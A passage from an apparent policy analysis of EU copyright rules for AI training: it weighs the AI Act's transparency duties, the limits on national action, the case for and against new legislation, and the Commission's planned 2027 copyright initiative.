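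The Commission could revise the template fastest. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promises to monitor how providers use the template and to review it where necessary. It also calls the Code "a dynamic and flexible instrument" and intends to update it based on experience. Article 56(8) of the AI Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging such updates.

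The Commission can't by itself make the template require more than a summary. Nor can it force companies to sign a stricter Code, which they can refuse to do, as Meta did with the first one.

A delegated act lets the Commission change technical parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. Article 53(6) of the AI Act allows this for Annex XI, which lists the documentation that providers must keep for the AI Office. The list already includes the type and provenance of training data. The Commission could require much more detail there, though it would have to justify the change by developments in technology. Better records would help the Office catch a provider whose public summary is wrong. But the records are confidential, so rightsholders still wouldn't see them, and most open-source providers don't have to keep them.

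Any change to a rightsholder's position in court needs legislation. A new directive can alter the effect of Article 4 without reopening the rest of the Copyright Directive, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

### How far one state can go alone

A single government can add few restrictions of its own to those in the AI Act. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems, except where it allows them to. A German law requiring OpenAI to publish a longer training-data summary would probably conflict with the Act.

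Copyright law leaves states more room to legislate, but not on the central questions. Every state must provide the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the copyright directive, so none can abolish it or limit it to non-commercial use. A national fee for mining under the exception would contradict the directive's preamble, under which states should not provide compensation for such uses.

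In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), the Court of Justice also ruled against a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books. The scheme let a collecting society authorise copies unless the author objected, but didn't ensure that each author was told about it. Since 2019, Article 12 of the Copyright Directive has allowed collecting societies to license works by non-members under certain conditions, including publicity and a right to opt out, but only for uses within the state's own territory. Spain drafted a scheme of this kind for AI in late 2024 and dropped it in early 2025 after creators objected. Even under a successful scheme, only companies that think they need a licence would buy one.

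Member states have the most freedom over rules of evidence. Article 2 of the 2004 enforcement directive lets them keep or adopt rules that are more favourable to rightsholders, so a national presumption of use, like the one in the French bill, has a reasonable legal footing. The presumption must still be fair and proportionate, and it would help only in that country's courts.

France is using both routes. Burnod (2026) reports in *IA et droit d'auteur* that on 19 November 2026 the bill was on the National Assembly's agenda, and rightsholders' representatives were pressing President Macron and his government to support the European initiative. Twelve states were then expected to back the initiative. France was among the fifteen a day later, so it may have been one of the last to join.

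A national payment for AI output is the least certain case. A state could argue that EU law doesn't regulate output that copies no protected work, and a provider would answer that the payment gets around Article 4. Even if the state won, the fifteen states could each set a different rate and define competing content differently. That would burden OpenAI, and a start-up much more, so companies that oppose an EU payment might still prefer it to separate national ones.

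### Is it too early for a new law?

Bitkom's argument for giving the current rules time to work is somewhat persuasive. Enforcement of the AI Act's copyright duties has only just begun, older models don't have to comply yet, and the Court of Justice hasn't ruled on Article 4. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the AI Act schedules its first full evaluation for August 2029. If the Commission proposes a law in 2027, it will know rather little about how well the existing duties work when properly enforced.

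Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* argued in May 2026 that the AI Act's copyright duties had shown little practical impact on developers outside the EU. The Commission could not yet fine anybody at that point, so this is weak evidence about what the duties can achieve.

Several years of enforcement would help lawmakers decide whether longer summaries are worth the trouble. But it won't make companies pay for works that existing law lets them use for free. Governments that want such a payment don't need to wait for the evaluation to learn that the law doesn't require one.

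Waiting would also mean a longer delay than it seems, because EU copyright law changes slowly. The Commission proposed the Copyright Directive in September 2016, and states had until 7 June 2021 to write it into national law, almost five years later. At the same speed, a directive proposed in the second quarter of 2027 would take effect in early 2032. If the Commission waited for the 2029 evaluation, authors would get nothing from a new law until about 2034. By then, developers might have trained many more generations of models on works that rightsholders could have reserved or been paid for.

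The same calculation supports the industry's other main objection, that legal uncertainty deters investment. A company that builds a data set under Article 4 today can't be sure that the exception will still apply to its next model, and negotiations could prolong that uncertainty for years. In its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), the American technology think tank ITIF asks the Commission to preserve and strengthen the mining exception, and stresses the effect on American companies that want to develop and deploy AI in Europe.

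Keeping the law as it is wouldn't remove the uncertainty, though. Judges still disagree about what counts as an opt-out, and governments told Denmark in 2025 that doubts about the law were holding back licensing. A clear rule could help developers as well as authors, but much depends on the drafting. A sentence specifying whether Article 4 covers generative AI would resolve much of the uncertainty, while a duty to pay "appropriately" for "competing" content would lead to years of legal disputes.

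Open Future reports that Mistral, the French developer, called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. This suggests that some developers would accept a new cost, presumably in return for more certainty, though one company's view doesn't show what the industry wants.

The unnamed governments that urged caution in the Danish questionnaire replied in the autumn of 2025, when the AI Act's duties were only a few months old, so waiting was more reasonable then than it is now. A government can also support creators while being cautious about regulation. Germany warned that foundation models could become more expensive or scarcer in the same submission that proposed its payment. The European Parliament similarly combined the two positions. Its report on copyright notes that the EU lags behind in AI and says that it is essential to "promote, rather than impede" generative AI in the public interest.

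The states can answer that some of them tried the AI Act first. In a 2025 Council of the EU note, *The value of the Culture and creative sectors*, Italy, Portugal and Spain asked for copyright safeguards and transparency in the Code of Practice. The final Code, published two months later, contained no commitment on payment. In May 2026 Portugal and Spain joined six other states in asking for an assessment of copyright law itself. A year in which nobody could yet enforce the Code was a weak test of it, but it was long enough to see what the Code left out.

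Authors' groups base their case on consent. GESAC said after the May debate that "Europe cannot build its AI future on the unauthorised use of creators' works". But if Article 4 covers training, the law already authorises much of this use even though the creators have not, so GESAC's complaint is more a reason to change the law than an accurate description of it.

A Wolters Kluwer post makes a more economic argument. The opt-out was supposed to give rightsholders bargaining power, but it hasn't, partly because there is no widely adopted standard and partly because most of the developers are outside the EU. The post concludes that legislation is justified, but expresses less confidence that the Commission understands the subject it would be legislating on.

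### What the Commission is planning

The Commission is working on a review of the Copyright Directive and a separate "targeted initiative" on copyright, creativity and innovation. Article 30 of the directive requires the review to take place no earlier than June 2026, and it includes the mining exceptions, according to the law firm CMS (2026). OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform* (2026), a notice from the Greek copyright organisation, reports that the initiative is planned as a directive.

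| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 May to 25 June 2026 | Call for evidence on the review and the new initiative |
| 29 September to 3 November 2026 | Targeted consultation on possible measures |
| First quarter of 2027 | AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors |
| Second quarter of 2027 | Legislative package that touches on copyright |

The date for the package comes from Cornelißen's account of the work programme. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026), a summary of the call for evidence, gives a slightly earlier date, early 2027, for a possible proposal.

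The Commission doesn't currently expect to reopen the 2019 directive, which *Copyright* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes as the product of an extremely fierce political and industrial battle. A separate law lets the Commission avoid another fight over the whole directive. Governments or Parliament could still try to change Article 4 through the new directive once negotiations begin.

The initiative also covers much more than AI. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*, the notice that opened the autumn consultation, lists piracy of live events, payments to performers and music producers, and copyright in scientific research. A government that cares mostly about piracy could therefore trade its support on AI for something it wants more, and disagreements over one subject could delay the others.

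The Commission wants to improve creators' pay and also make it easier for AI companies to use protected content. Open Future points out that these aims conflict, because stricter opt-outs restrict access to data while broader exceptions leave rightsholders unpaid. It thinks individual licences can't solve this, since the largest developers sign them with the largest rightsholders, and proposes its collective payment instead.

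In its response of 19 October, Creative Commons instead calls for a levy to fund the open information ecosystem in general, without giving rightsholders a right to payment. It also asks the Commission to broaden Article 3 for research and to develop an EU register of opt-outs. Such a levy would support archives and open resources, but it wouldn't meet Weimer's demand that whoever uses creative work must pay for it.

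One option in the call for evidence is mediation or arbitration to help the two sides agree on licences. Wolters Kluwer argues that this makes sense only when a chatbot fetches particular works to answer a question, because one can then trace which articles it used and price them. In training, each work contributes a tiny amount that nobody can measure, so the post favours a collective payment or levy. It warns that the Commission treats both training and fetching as "use of works by AI", and that this confusion could carry over into the impact assessment and then the law. The warning seems right, because an arbitrator could plausibly set a fee for a newspaper whose articles a chatbot summarises every day, but would have almost no basis for setting one for an illustrator's sixty pictures used in training.

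The European Commission hasn't promised a compulsory payment, a presumption of use or a list of works. In its reply to Parliament, it says it will "explore the need" for measures on licensing and for new ways to help rightsholders get information about the use of their works. It sounds a little firmer on enforcement, where it says it will "investigate measures" to strengthen rightsholders' position.

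So the Commission was already preparing a proposal when the fifteen states asked for one on 20 November, and their request was mainly a way to influence its timing and contents. Germany kept pressing the Commission. 24 Orë's *Trembëdhjetë vende të BE-së kërkojnë që kompanitë e inteligjencës artificiale të paguajnë* (2026), an Albanian news report, dates the thirteen states' appeal for compulsory payment to Thursday 3 December, which makes it more likely that this was a second appeal and not a miscount of the states in the first.
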